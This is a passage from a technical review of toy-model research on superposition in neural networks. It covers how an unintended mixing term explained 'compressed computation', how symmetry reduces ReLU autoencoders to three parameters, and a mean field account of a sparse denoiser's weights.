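This works because the loss ignores false readings at the other 99 outputs. Suppose the feature directions are 100 vectors of length one, evenly spaced around a circle. A lone feature at amplitude 1 gives the correct reading at its own output, so its loss is zero. But the outputs for its nearest neighbours read 0.998, and the squares of the false readings add up to 49. Ordinary squared error would therefore be 49, compared with 1 for returning zero everywhere.

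When only the target is active, a single hidden dimension can bring this loss to zero. If every weight is 1, all 100 outputs equal the target's amplitude, so the output doesn't identify the target.

Roe and Goldstein spent about 30 hours on the experiment and were not confident in its findings. They acknowledge that much of the result comes from the loss, since selecting one output acts like a hidden nonlinearity. A commenter on the post reported that similar losses at Apollo, an AI safety organization, had made the task "unrealistically easy". The experiment shows that the usual claim about linear networks depends on the loss. But it provides little evidence about recovering features from interference, because the loss never penalizes the network for most of the interference it causes.

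### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

A mistake is harder to notice when the loss is ordinary squared error and the unintended help comes from the architecture. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network, trained as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had n = 100 features and m = 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature was active with probability p = 0.01, at an amplitude between −1 and 1, and its target output was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

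The input first passes through a fixed matrix E, which assigns each feature a random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and add their outputs back into it. The transpose Eᵀ then reads out the 100 results. Because the neurons add to the embedded input instead of replacing it, the input also reaches the output directly, through the residual connection. This connection was meant to supply the xᵢ in the target, leaving only ReLU(xᵢ) for the neurons to compute.

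The baseline for comparison is the naive solution, which here ignores 50 of the 100 ReLUs. An active feature is positive half the time, and the square of a positive amplitude averages 1/3, so ignoring a feature costs 1/6 whenever it is active. Averaged over all features, the naive loss is

(1 − m/n)/6 = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

This figure is the mean squared error divided by p, which makes losses at different sparsities comparable. The trained network reached about 0.06.

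Its behavior also looked like superposition. Several neurons contributed to each feature, and the network treated all 100 features nearly the same. When one feature was active at amplitude 1, its output was about 1.6 instead of the target of 2. Braun and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the squared-error loss, which would have been higher overall if the outputs were scaled up.

They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they gave it a separate name, compressed computation. They said they chose the 1,000-dimensional embedding because the trained network beat the naive baseline at that size. Narrower embeddings caused more interference and gave worse results. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) later reused the network as a test case.

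### The unintended part of the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the source of the advantage by writing out what the fixed parts of the network do. Heimersheim was an author of both papers. If U and V are the neurons' trainable input and output weights, the network's output is

Eᵀ(Ex + V·ReLU(UEx)) = EᵀEx + W_out ReLU(W_in x)

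with W_in = UE and W_out = EᵀV. Training cannot change the first term, EᵀEx. Subtracting it from the target x + ReLU(x) leaves what the neurons actually have to produce:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

If the feature directions were perpendicular, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I and M would be zero. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, so the off-diagonal entries of M are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. The neurons therefore have to add a small amount of every other feature to each output to cancel the fixed read-out's errors.

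This makes the task harder for the naive solution, whose loss rises by about 0.033 to 0.116 because it fails to reproduce Mx. Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate this adjusted baseline and kept the clean value of 0.0833 as their reference. The trained network's loss is lower than both values.

| Network | Target for the neurons | Loss per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Returns zero | ReLU(x) | 0.167 |
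| Naive solution | ReLU(x) | 0.083 |
| Naive solution, ignoring M | ReLU(x) + Mx | 0.116 |
| Trained network | ReLU(x) + Mx | about 0.06 |
| Trained network, sparse inputs | ReLU(x) | no better than 0.083 |

### Removing and scaling the mixing matrix

Writing M into the target let Bhagat and colleagues drop the embedding and the residual connection and vary M directly. They first checked that this simpler network reproduced the original results when M came from the embedding. A matrix of random entries with standard deviation 0.02 gave a similar pattern of losses, and a symmetric random matrix matched the original almost exactly. The advantage therefore did not depend on any special property of the embedding.

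They then set M to zero, and for sparse inputs the trained network no longer beat the naive loss. If it had been computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, it should have kept its advantage on this clean target.

Sharing neurons cannot beat the naive solution, at least when only one feature is active. For positive amplitudes, the response to each feature is a fixed list of 100 numbers multiplied by the amplitude. Every such list is a linear combination of the 50 columns of W_out, so the matrix formed by the 100 lists has rank at most 50. The ideal matrix is the identity. Any matrix of rank m differs from the n-by-n identity by at least n − m in total squared error, so the loss is at least (n − m)/(6n), which equals the naive loss. The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues is not bound by this limit because it has a ReLU at every output.

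The low loss depended on M remaining in the target. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M present and then continued its training with M = 0, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. So the mixing did not help merely by steering training toward a good solution that would also work on the clean target.

They also varied the standard deviation σ of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as σ increased to about 0.03, then rose again. Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single training runs without reported seeds or error bars, so the exact position of the minimum is uncertain.

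The rank argument explains the general shape. With mixing, the ideal response to a lone positive feature is a column of I + M instead of a column of I. The identity is equally large in all 100 directions, so 50 neurons miss half of it whichever directions they cover. I + M is larger in some directions than in others, and the neurons can cover the 50 largest. For the original embedding, this lowers the minimum error on positive inputs from 0.083 to about 0.048. A network that returns zero for negative inputs misses the mixing on those inputs, which adds about 0.017. The total of 0.065 is close to the trained network's 0.06. As σ grows, the reduction in error on positive inputs grows in proportion to σ, while the added error on negative inputs grows in proportion to σ². For a symmetric random M, the calculated loss is lowest near σ = 0.03.

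### Comparing the weights with M

If the network exploits M in this way, its neurons should cover the directions along which I + M is largest. These are the eigenvectors of M with the most positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a vector that M only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues.

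They also multiplied each eigenvector by W_outW_in, which is the network with its ReLUs removed. Only the leading 50 or so eigenvectors kept their direction, with a sharp drop around the 50th. The entries of W_outW_in were strongly correlated with those of M, apart from a constant offset on the diagonal. These comparisons are correlational, but they agree with the removal tests.

Bhagat and colleagues used a pattern in the trained weights to build a similar network without training. Both weight matrices were sparse, and nearly all the entries of W_in were zero or positive. So they applied semi-non-negative matrix factorization to the mixing matrix, which approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices, one with no negative entries. They used the non-negative factor as W_in. In such a network, a lone positive feature passes through the ReLUs unchanged, and a lone negative feature switches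 every neuron off.

The factorized network beat the naive loss over a range of σ, and its loss curve had a similar shape to the trained network's. But its loss was higher than the trained network's, it beat the naive loss over a narrower range of σ, and its weights were less sparse. Mixing is enough to produce an advantage over the naive loss, but the factorization does not recover the full algorithm. Bhagat and colleagues say they did not completely reverse-engineer the network.

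### Checks for other networks

The first check is to calculate the naive solution's loss on the exact target that the neurons have to fit. If the network can imitate a bias, the baseline should include one too. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks did this when trained on dense inputs, with p of about 0.2 or more. These networks computed roughly half the features with one neuron each and gave the outputs for the rest a positive offset. The architecture has no biases, but each of those remaining outputs can take a small positive weight from every neuron. When inputs are dense, the sum of many neurons' activity varies relatively little, so it can act as a bias.

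A hand-built network of this kind matched or beat the networks trained on clean, dense data. Without this comparison, the trained networks' better-than-naive loss could have been mistaken for a sign of superposition. At p = 1, the best offset lowers the loss from 0.083 to about 0.053. The offset helps much less when inputs are sparse, and at p = 0.02 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that this bias-emulating baseline had a fourth-power loss only about 7% below the naive one.

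An average loss can also hide which features the network computes, so the error of each feature should be plotted separately. With the naive solution, the errors fall into two groups, one near zero and one near the error of returning zero. With a network that shares neurons evenly, they fall in a single narrow band. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the errors divided by their mean, summarizes this spread in one number. For an exact naive solution it is √(m/(n − m)), or 1 when n = 2m. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a coefficient of 0.999 for their network trained with squared error and about 0.03 for the one trained with fourth-power error.

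Similar errors on all features are not sufficient evidence, however, because a network that returns zero for every feature has them too. The network of Braun and colleagues had a loss below the naive value and treated all features nearly equally, but its advantage still came from the mixing.

Testing each network at several values of p helps show that training finds two different solutions. Networks trained at p below about 0.05 did well on sparse inputs and less well on dense ones. Networks trained on dense inputs had a constant per-feature loss on sparse inputs and did better on dense ones. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which made this difference hard to see.

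A final check is to list every fixed path from the input to the output and subtract its contribution from the target. Any remaining term other than the intended function could produce false success. In the compressed-computation network, reading out with the pseudoinverse of E instead of its transpose would make M exactly zero while keeping the residual connection. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection instead. Their network still learned the naive solution when trained with squared error, so removing the unintended path was not enough to make it share neurons.

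## Using symmetry to solve the ReLU autoencoder

The toy autoencoder has no residual connection, and its target is simply its input, so no unintended term in the target can lower its loss. It also becomes easier to analyze as it grows. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved the version with separate encoder and decoder matrices:

x′ = ReLU(W_out W_in x + b)

All n features are equally important, and each is active independently with the same probability p. Active amplitudes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The group trained networks of many sizes on freshly sampled inputs until the loss stopped falling, then looked for regularities that become exact as n grows.

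### Symmetry in the trained weights

The output depends on the two weight matrices only through their product, G = W_out W_in. This is an n-by-n matrix of rank at most m, and its entry Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature j contributes to output i.

Swapping any two features leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. If G had exactly the same symmetry, it would have one value along the diagonal and one value everywhere else. But a matrix of that form has rank at least n − 1 unless all its entries are equal, which would make the features indistinguishable. A network with far fewer neurons than features can therefore be symmetric only statistically. The off-diagonal entries of G vary, but every row has the same diagonal value and the same off-diagonal mean and spread.

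Trained networks come close to this. In one with n = 512 and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01, the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01, and the off-diagonal entries were much smaller and scattered around zero. Cowsik and colleagues repeated the measurements over a grid of sparsities and ratios m/n. At n = 128, the diagonal entries varied noticeably when p and m/n were both small. The variation shrank as n grew, and at n = 8,192 the interference had nearly the same variance at every output.

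### From n² weights to three numbers

If every diagonal entry equals g and every bias equals b, output i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(g(xᵢ + νᵢ) + b), where νᵢ = (1/g)·Σ_{j≠i} Gᵢⱼxⱼ

The interference νᵢ is a sum of many independent contributions, so the central limit theorem makes it approximately Gaussian, as long as a few weights don't dominate the sum. Cowsik and colleagues checked this condition with the Lyapunov ratio, which divides Σ|Gᵢⱼ|³ by (ΣGᵢⱼ²)^(3/2) for each row. The ratio is 1 if a single weight dominates and about 1/√n if all the weights have the same size. Its largest value over all rows fell toward zero as n grew.

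The Gaussian approximation requires a large np, because only active features contribute to the sum, and about np features are active at a time. With p = 0.01, that is about 82 terms at n = 8,192 but only about 5 at n = 512, where the approximation is much rougher.

A mean and a standard deviation fully specify a Gaussian, and the bias can cancel the mean. Three numbers therefore describe the whole network: the gain g, the bias b and the standard deviation σ of the interference. This simplification depends on the ReLU acting after the interference is summed, so a network with its nonlinearity in the hidden layer needs a different calculation.

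The average loss per feature is then

L = (1−p)·E[ReLU(gν + b)²] + p·E[(a − ReLU(g(a + ν) + b))²]

The first term is the error from false activations, and the second is the error on active features. Guo and colleagues give a closed form for the expectation in the first term. Written with the threshold t = −b/(gσ), which measures the bias in units of the interference, it is

g²σ²·[(1 + t²)·Q(t) − t·φ(t)]

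Here φ is the density of a standard normal variable and Q(t) is the probability that the variable exceeds t. The bracket equals 0.5 at t = 0, 0.075 at t = 1, 0.006 at t = 2 and 0.0002 at t = 3. A moderate negative bias therefore removes almost all the error from inactive features.

### The least possible interference

Training can choose g and b freely, but not σ. Suppose we divide G by g, so that its diagonal entries are 1 and its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m, and the squares of all the entries add up to at least as much. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and averaging over the rows leaves at least n/m − 1 per row. Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, which gives

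σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)·(n/m − 1)

Equality requires a symmetric G with m equal nonzero eigenvalues. Any such matrix is a multiple of WᵀW for some W whose columns form a tight frame. In the symmetric solution, a separate decoder therefore has no advantage over the transpose of the encoder.

### False activations against underestimated amplitudes

With p = 0.01 and four features per neuron, the smallest possible σ is almost exactly 0.1. The table shows the two terms of the loss, in units of 10⁻⁴, for several choices of gain and bias.

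| Gain | Bias | Error from inactive features | Error from active features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.9 | 50.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | −0.3 | below 0.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

With a gain of 1 and no bias, the network does worse than returning zero for every feature. It reads active features almost correctly, but it gives a small false reading for half of the inactive ones, and there are 99 inactive features for each active one. With 10,000 features, a typical input produces about 4,950 false readings.

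A bias of −0.2 reduces the number of false activations to about 225, with an average size of 0.04. But it also makes the outputs for strong features 0.2 too low on average, and the outputs for features with amplitudes below 0.2 are usually zero. A bias of −0.3 removes nearly all false activations, but lowering the outputs this much adds more error than it removes.

Raising the gain recovers part of the lost amplitude. The last row of the table shows the best combination of gain and bias. With these settings, the autoencoder outputs on average 1.05 for an amplitude of 1, 0.85 for 0.85 and 0.37 for 0.5, and it usually misses amplitudes below 0.23. The best linear decoder at the same width has a loss of 24.8, eight times the autoencoder's.

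The diagonal entries of trained networks exceed 1 to compensate for the negative bias. If the ReLU never cut off an active feature and false activations did not matter, the best gain for a bias b and uniform amplitudes would be 1 + 1.5|b|. A bias of −0.18 gives 1.27, close to the 1.29 in the trained network. In the worked case this formula gives 1.47, which is too high because a larger gain also magnifies false activations.

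When there are so few neurons that σ exceeds the amplitudes, no threshold separates signal from interference. The best gain then falls toward zero because smaller outputs reduce squared error, as they do in a linear decoder.

### Weights built by hand

To test the description, Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix with the required symmetry and the smallest possible σ, without training it. They started from a Hadamard matrix, an n-by-n table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. The simplest construction requires n to be a power of two. They picked m rows at random and used the m signs in column i as the direction of feature i. The overlap of two features is the number of signs that match minus the number that differ, divided by m.

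Every diagonal entry of the resulting matrix is exactly 1, and all m nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so σ reaches its lower bound. In the standard construction, every row also contains the same set of numbers in a different order, which makes the interference statistics identical at every output. A plot of the matrix for n = 256 and m = 40 shows a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug, which gives the paper its title.

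The group then numerically optimized the only remaining parameters, the gain and bias. They plotted the resulting loss against m/n for representative values of p, alongside the losses of trained networks and the best linear networks. The hand-built and trained networks had essentially the same loss. Both did much better than the linear networks until m/n approached 1.

The trained matrices have no fractal pattern, so the match shows that the pattern is irrelevant to performance. The individual overlaps affect the average loss almost entirely through σ, but they still determine which features interfere on a particular input. The three numbers can be used to predict how often a false activation will occur, but not which output it will occur in. The numbers also don't explain how training finds a nearly optimal arrangement.

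Guo and colleagues found that the overlaps have a small effect that σ does not capture. They trained autoencoders whose feature directions all had the same length and reconstructed the distribution of the interference from the measured overlaps. Its variance was as small as possible, but when m/n was not small, the distribution was lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian has. Only large positive values pass the ReLU at an inactive output, so training had reduced the false activations below the Gaussian prediction. When they replaced the Gaussian with the measured distribution, the predicted loss matched the trained loss. The lopsidedness disappeared as m/n went to zero.

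They also trained a network with fixed random directions, so it learned only one shared length and one shared bias. Its loss curve had the same general shape, but random directions make the variance of the interference larger by a factor of 1/(1 − m/n), which is a third more at four features per neuron.

### How fast the loss falls

The three-parameter formula also gives the loss at high sparsity. When m/n is far below p, interference overwhelms the signal and the loss stays near p/3, the loss from always outputting zero. It starts to drop around m/n = p, where the number of neurons equals the average number of active features per input.

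Beyond that point, σ² is about pn/(3m), which is small. To suppress false activations at the many inactive outputs, the threshold must be roughly σ·√(log(1/p)). This shifts the active readings by the same amount, and the resulting squared error gives a loss of at most order p²(n/m)·log(1/p). Cowsik and colleagues proved a lower bound of order p²n/m. For rare features, the loss therefore falls from order p to nearly order p² while n is still much larger than m.

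Guo and colleagues derived the leading term for the ReLU explicitly:

L ≈ 2·Var(a)·p²·(n/m − 1)·ln(1/p)

The variance of the active amplitudes, Var(a), appears because the gain can correct the bias exactly at only one amplitude. This term would be zero if every active feature had the same amplitude. The formula is a limit for very sparse features, and for the worked case it gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴.

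### Would another decoder do better?

The lower bound applies to any decoder that processes each reading separately, not just the ReLU, even if the decoder also selects which readings to keep. It therefore covers the gated encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, k-sparse autoencoders (which keep only the k largest readings), and activation functions that set readings below a threshold to zero and pass the rest unchanged. These decoders can detect active features better than a ReLU, but each amplitude estimate still contains the interference in its own reading.

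In the worked case, passing readings above 0.35 unchanged and setting the others to zero reduces the loss only from 3.1 to about 2.8. A decoder given the exact set of active features, making the best estimate of each amplitude from that feature's reading alone, would still have a loss of 0.8.

Cowsik and colleagues conclude that changes of this kind can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. However, their bounds leave a gap of log(1/p), and the formula of Guo and colleagues indicates that the ReLU's loss includes this factor when amplitudes vary. If amplitudes are uniformly distributed, the loss is about ½·ln(1/p) times the error due to interference alone. This factor is 2.3 for p = 0.01 and 6.9 for p = 10⁻⁶, so the possible gain grows very slowly as p decreases.

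Sparse optimization avoids the limit because it uses all the readings together. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may need a more elaborate decoder when amplitudes must be precise, such as when a researcher puts the reconstruction back into a language model.

### Theorems without the Gaussian assumption

Mathematical results from 2026 support parts of this account without treating the interference as Gaussian. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied decoders that apply an odd power r, with amplitudes drawn from a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian. They proved that no choice of weights can reduce the total squared error by more than a constant times m, compared with returning zero. About np features are active, so a network with m much smaller than np can remove only a small part of the error, which agrees with the point at which the ReLU autoencoder's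 loss starts to fall. The proof does not depend on the power function, and the bound holds even if the decoder knows which features are active.

For very sparse features, the best reduction is of order p·mʳ, because the r-th power of a reading is a linear function of the mʳ products of r hidden values. The decoder therefore acts like a linear decoder on a layer of width mʳ. To achieve this reduction, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner needed mʳ directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√m. The largest overlap between random directions is too big by a factor of √(log m), so they used finite fields to construct the directions.

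They think gradient descent is unlikely to find such a structured solution. It may not need to, since trained ReLU networks match the Persian rug's loss without its structure. Whether the same holds for power functions is an open question. In numerical optimization with r = 3, n = 6,000 and 10 or 15 neurons, the reduction was proportional to p when p was small, as the theorem predicts.

The recovery theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for random on/off features also gives explicit widths. For a tight frame of unit vectors in which no two overlap by more than μ, the ReLU decoder identifies the whole active set with probability at least 1 − ε when

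np ≤ m·(1/(8·ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6)

For n = 10,000, np = 50 and ε = 0.01, this requires more than 5,800 neurons. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with the same n and np, the autoencoder represented every feature with 350 neurons. The theorem requires all 10,000 features to be classified correctly on 99% of inputs, which is much stricter than requiring a low average squared error.

The theorem also explains why trained networks have uniform negative biases. If the directions sum to zero, the proof uses the same bias, −½ + p, for every feature.

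If all overlaps have the same size and n is larger than m + 1, then all but at most one feature must have both positive and negative overlaps. For n = 2m, each sign accounts for roughly a quarter or more of such a feature's overlaps. This rules out the most lopsided arrangements, but it is a weaker condition than the near-zero mean that Cowsik and colleagues measured.

### Where the assumptions fail

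The analysis works only when there are many features and many of them are active at once. With five features in two dimensions, a readout has only four possible sources of interference, and the exact angles of the pentagon determine the loss, so averages over rows describe such a network poorly.

Even with a large n, the symmetric solution can fail if there are too few neurons. Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders with n = 10,000 equally important features, using the same matrix for encoding and decoding. In narrow layers, the network gave some features directions of similar, substantial length and dropped the rest, giving them directions of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. As the number of neurons, m, increased, the group of dropped features shrank and then disappeared.

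The split occurs because dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, while representing it adds a loss from interference that decreases as the width m grows. The critical width is twice the width at which these two amounts are equal, because each added feature also increases the interference on all the others. For 50 active features and the amplitudes in these experiments, the asymptotic formula gives a critical width of about 265 neurons.

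This is hard to reconcile with Cowsik and colleagues' finding that symmetry develops at every point of their grid as n grows. Matching losses cannot show whether symmetry develops in very narrow layers, because the loss is close to p/3 whether the network drops most features or represents all of them badly.

Unequal features break the symmetry directly. The importance weights that Elhage and colleagues used give the network a reason to protect some features more than others, and differences in frequency have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues made each feature's probability of being active decline as a power of its rank, then measured the share of the m dimensions that each feature occupies. More frequent features occupied larger shares and received less interference, so they needed a less negative bias. The network needed more neurons to represent every feature, but its loss was lower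 than with equal probabilities, whereas a formula that contains only the average probability predicts no change.

Correlations between features can affect the loss even when all features are interchangeable. If features tend to be active together, the number of active features varies more from input to input, and so does the strength of the interference. The same bias must then work for inputs with little interference and inputs with a lot, which raises the loss.

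When correlations are more structured, interference may no longer behave like noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that if the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, a linear autoencoder can arrange them so that inactive features receive no interference. Other features can then reinforce the signal, and ν is no longer independent of x. In one example, ReLU autoencoders with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged their features in a circle that followed the main correlations in the data. With six or more, they used antipodal pairs. Cowsik and colleagues expect real features to be strongly correlated, and they suggest that the problem may still be simple enough to solve when a sparse graph describes the correlations.

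## Predicting the weights of a sparse denoiser with mean field theory

The three-number description of the ReLU autoencoder does not apply to networks whose only nonlinearity is in the hidden layer, where one neuron may serve many features. In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob of Principles of Intelligence, a research organization formerly called PIBBSS, described what such a network learns when trained to remove noise from sparse inputs. Lucas Teixeira collaborated on the experiments, and the physicist Zohar Ringel helped develop part of the theory. Vaintrob's informal blog post, which he called preliminary, shows the trained weights and outlines an explanation of their pattern but omits the calculations behind the theory.

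### The task and the loss

The input is a list of n numbers, x = x* + ξ, where x* is the clean list and ξ is noise. Two or three entries of x* are 1 and the rest are 0. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation well below 1 in each entry. The network has to output x*, which amounts to rounding each entry of x to the nearest whole number. The task comes from a theoretical paper on computation in superposition by Hänni, Vaintrob and others, who built a denoising network by hand but did not train one.

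The trained network has no biases and applies its nonlinearity φ only in the hidden layer:

h = φ(W_in x), with φ(z) = tanh(z)³

y = W_out h

In the main experiment, n = 3,072 entries have to pass through m = 1,024 neurons. This makes the task difficult because the entries interfere with each other, and no later nonlinearity can remove the interference. The noise is low enough that rounding each entry separately would be easy.

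Plain squared error works badly here because, as in the compressed-computation network, every output is a combination of the decoder's m columns. With three features per neuron, no weights or activation function can bring the squared error more than about a third below that of returning zero everywhere, and input noise makes even that reduction hard to achieve.

This is why Vaintrob rebalanced the loss. With two active features, inactive outputs outnumber active ones by 1,535 to 1, so active outputs need a much larger loss weight to have a comparable influence. The write-up does not give the loss weights.

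### Why tanh cubed?

Vaintrob chose the activation function to simplify the theory. It is smooth, bounded and odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), and its slope at zero is zero.

| Input to the neuron | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 3.0 | 0.99 |

The flat region around zero acts as a soft threshold, so the network can suppress small inputs without a bias term. Suppose a neuron takes 100 features as input with a weight of 1.5 each, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.01. The combined noise is about 0.15, which the activation function reduces to 0.003, while a single active feature gives an output of 0.74.

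Because the function is bounded, two active features on the same neuron give an output of 0.99, not twice the 0.74 that one gives. The function is also odd, so reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. This reduces the number of arrangements that the theory has to distinguish.

### Weights with and without superposition

Two weights connect each feature to each neuron, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Vaintrob plotted each pair of weights as a dot, with the encoder weight on one axis and the decoder weight on the other. The plot for the network with 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons has about 3.1 million dots. For comparison, Vaintrob trained a second network on a similar task, with the same number of weights but more neurons than features. Both networks trained on effectively unlimited data until they reached a minimum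 of the loss.

In the network without superposition, the weights take only five values, apart from small numerical errors. Each neuron handles at most one feature, but a feature may have more than one neuron. Features with the same number of neurons are interchangeable, so they have the same weights apart from sign. Five values would fit a network where each feature has one of two possible numbers of neurons, with a positive and a negative weight for each number and zero for unused connections.

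With superposition, the dots form three clusters. In a smaller model that Vaintrob used to illustrate them, most encoder weights are near 0, and the rest are near 1.5 or −1.5. The main network's clusters are arranged similarly, but the dots within each are scattered irregularly. The features are as interchangeable as in the other network, so nothing in the data explains why one weight in a cluster is slightly larger than another.

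In Vaintrob's explanation, each encoder weight settles early in training near zero, the positive value or the negative value. The resulting coarse pattern can be written as a matrix S with entries 0, 1 and −1. The weights then adjust slightly to reach the lowest loss near that pattern, and there is usually only one such minimum. Vaintrob describes only the encoder this way because, once it is fixed, the best decoder can be found by a weighted linear regression of the clean features on the hidden values.

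### Frustration

The coarse pattern is irregular because the network cannot meet all the conditions that would lower its loss. Physicists call this frustration. The standard example has three spins at the corners of a triangle. Each spin points up or down, and each pair has lower energy if its two spins point in opposite directions. If the first spin is up and the second is down, the third must match one of them, so at least one pair always points in the same direction.

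Six of the eight possible arrangements are equally good, each leaving exactly one pair unsatisfied. Four spins around a square have no such conflict, because they can alternate between up and down. They have only two best arrangements, and reversing every spin turns one into the other. On a large triangular lattice, the number of best arrangements grows exponentially with the number of spins, and most of them look disordered.

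In the denoiser, two features interfere least if they use different neurons, but not every pair can do this when there are more features than neurons. With three features and two neurons, for example, at least two features must share a neuron.

Vaintrob adds in a footnote that all the nonzero encoder weights into a given neuron have the same sign. This makes sense because active features always have the value 1, so two active features with weights of 1.5 and −1.5 into the same neuron would cancel, and the neuron would detect neither. Which sign a neuron's weights share doesn't affect the output, because the activation function is odd. The coarse pattern therefore depends only on which features have nonzero weights into each neuron.

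### Why a random pattern works well

Vaintrob's simplified theory predicts that almost any random pattern of encoder weights is close to optimal. In such a pattern, each weight is nonzero with probability ρ, independently of the others, and each neuron gets a random sign. The theory also predicts the best value of ρ, but the write-up does not report it.

If ρ = 1/32, for example, each feature uses 32 of the 1,024 neurons on average, and each neuron reads 96 features. Two features share one neuron on average. About 37% of pairs share none, 37% share one and 26% share two or more. Two active features switch on about 63 neurons, and an inactive feature typically uses two of them. If the decoder averages over each feature's 32 neurons, the false reading for the inactive feature is about one sixteenth of a true reading.

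A better arrangement of connections could not reduce the average amount of sharing. A neuron that reads 96 features is shared by 4,560 pairs of features. Over 1,024 neurons, this adds up to 4.67 million cases of a pair sharing a neuron. There are 4.72 million pairs of features, so each pair shares 0.99 neurons on average. A better arrangement can only distribute the sharing more evenly, for example by preventing any pair from sharing several neurons.

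Vaintrob expects the true minima to have some structure of this kind, which would make them slightly better than random patterns, but reports that random patterns explain the trained networks well. One could test how much the structure matters by comparing the pattern of connections with a random graph, or by comparing the trained network's loss with the loss reached from a randomly chosen pattern. Comparing losses is the more direct test, since a large gap would show that training had found something important that the random pattern lacks. The write-up gives no figures for either comparison.

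### How the pattern shifts each weight

In a random pattern of connections, one feature may share its neurons with unusually many others, while another has several neurons that almost no other feature uses. The best value for a weight depends on this local overlap.

The effect can be written down approximately. Let c be the centre of a weight's cluster and c + δ its final value. For small δ, the loss changes by roughly

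½κδ² − fδ

where κ measures how steeply the loss rises away from the centre, and f is the combined effect of the other weights. The minimum is at δ = f/κ. In the network without superposition, equivalent weights have the same f, so they all shift by the same amount and the cluster shrinks to a point. With superposition, f differs from weight to weight. It is a sum of many small contributions from a nearly random pattern, so the central limit theorem suggests that the shifts should be approximately Gaussian.

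Physicists call such randomness quenched, or frozen, because it stays fixed while the rest of the system adjusts to it. It often comes from outside the system, as with impurities in a semiconductor or, similarly, the particular examples in a neural network's finite training set. In the denoiser, the data are effectively unlimited and all features are equivalent, so the frozen pattern must arise during training. Vaintrob compares this to the magnetic domains that form in iron.

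The weights of the network without superposition show almost no scatter after similar training, so numerical error and unfinished training are unlikely to explain the scatter in the other network. But the two networks differ in both n and m, and the comparison alone does not show that the frozen pattern determines the individual shifts. The write-up does not report a stronger test, which would calculate δ for each weight from the measured pattern and compare it with the trained value.

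### Mean field self-consistency

Vaintrob used mean field theory to predict where the clusters lie and how many weights belong to each. The method replaces the separate interactions among many parts of a system with their combined effect, called the background. Each part responds to the background, which is made up of all the parts together. For example, a bakery depends on the wider economy, but the economy barely changes if one bakery closes.

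These two relationships form a loop. If F gives the distribution of neurons that a background produces, and G gives the background that a distribution of neurons produces, the background B must satisfy

B = G(F(B))

The neurons in a self-consistent solution are independent once the background is known, but they need not be independent otherwise. The background can carry complicated information about how they work together.

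In *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan demonstrated this on a different task. They trained a wide network with two inputs, one hidden layer and a bounded activation function. Each neuron has only two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a shape like a four-leaf clover.

They then froze this network and used it as the background for 2,048 new neurons. Each new neuron started from random weights and trained on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output, without interacting with the other new neurons. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover shape, and a network assembled from them had a loss very similar to the original's. The match disappeared when the researchers used the wrong background, so training neurons one at a time does not automatically produce it.

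It may seem odd that neurons trained on a network's remaining error can reproduce the whole network. The equations of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, show how this can happen. They studied networks trained with weight decay, which favours small weights, and with random noise of strength T added to the updates. In a wide network, the weights w of a neuron then have a probability proportional to exp(−S(w)), where

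S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/(2m))·[Σ t(x)φ(w·x)]²

The constants σ_w² and σ_a² set the typical size of the weights in the two layers. The sum runs over the training examples, and t(x) is the remaining error on example x divided by T. The first term favours small weights, and the second favours neurons whose responses match the remaining error. If no error remained, the second term would vanish and the weights would return to a Gaussian distribution around zero. The trained network therefore keeps a small error, just large enough to hold the weights at their learned values. Dividing by T lets even a small error have a strong effect.

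### A prediction checked against 200 networks

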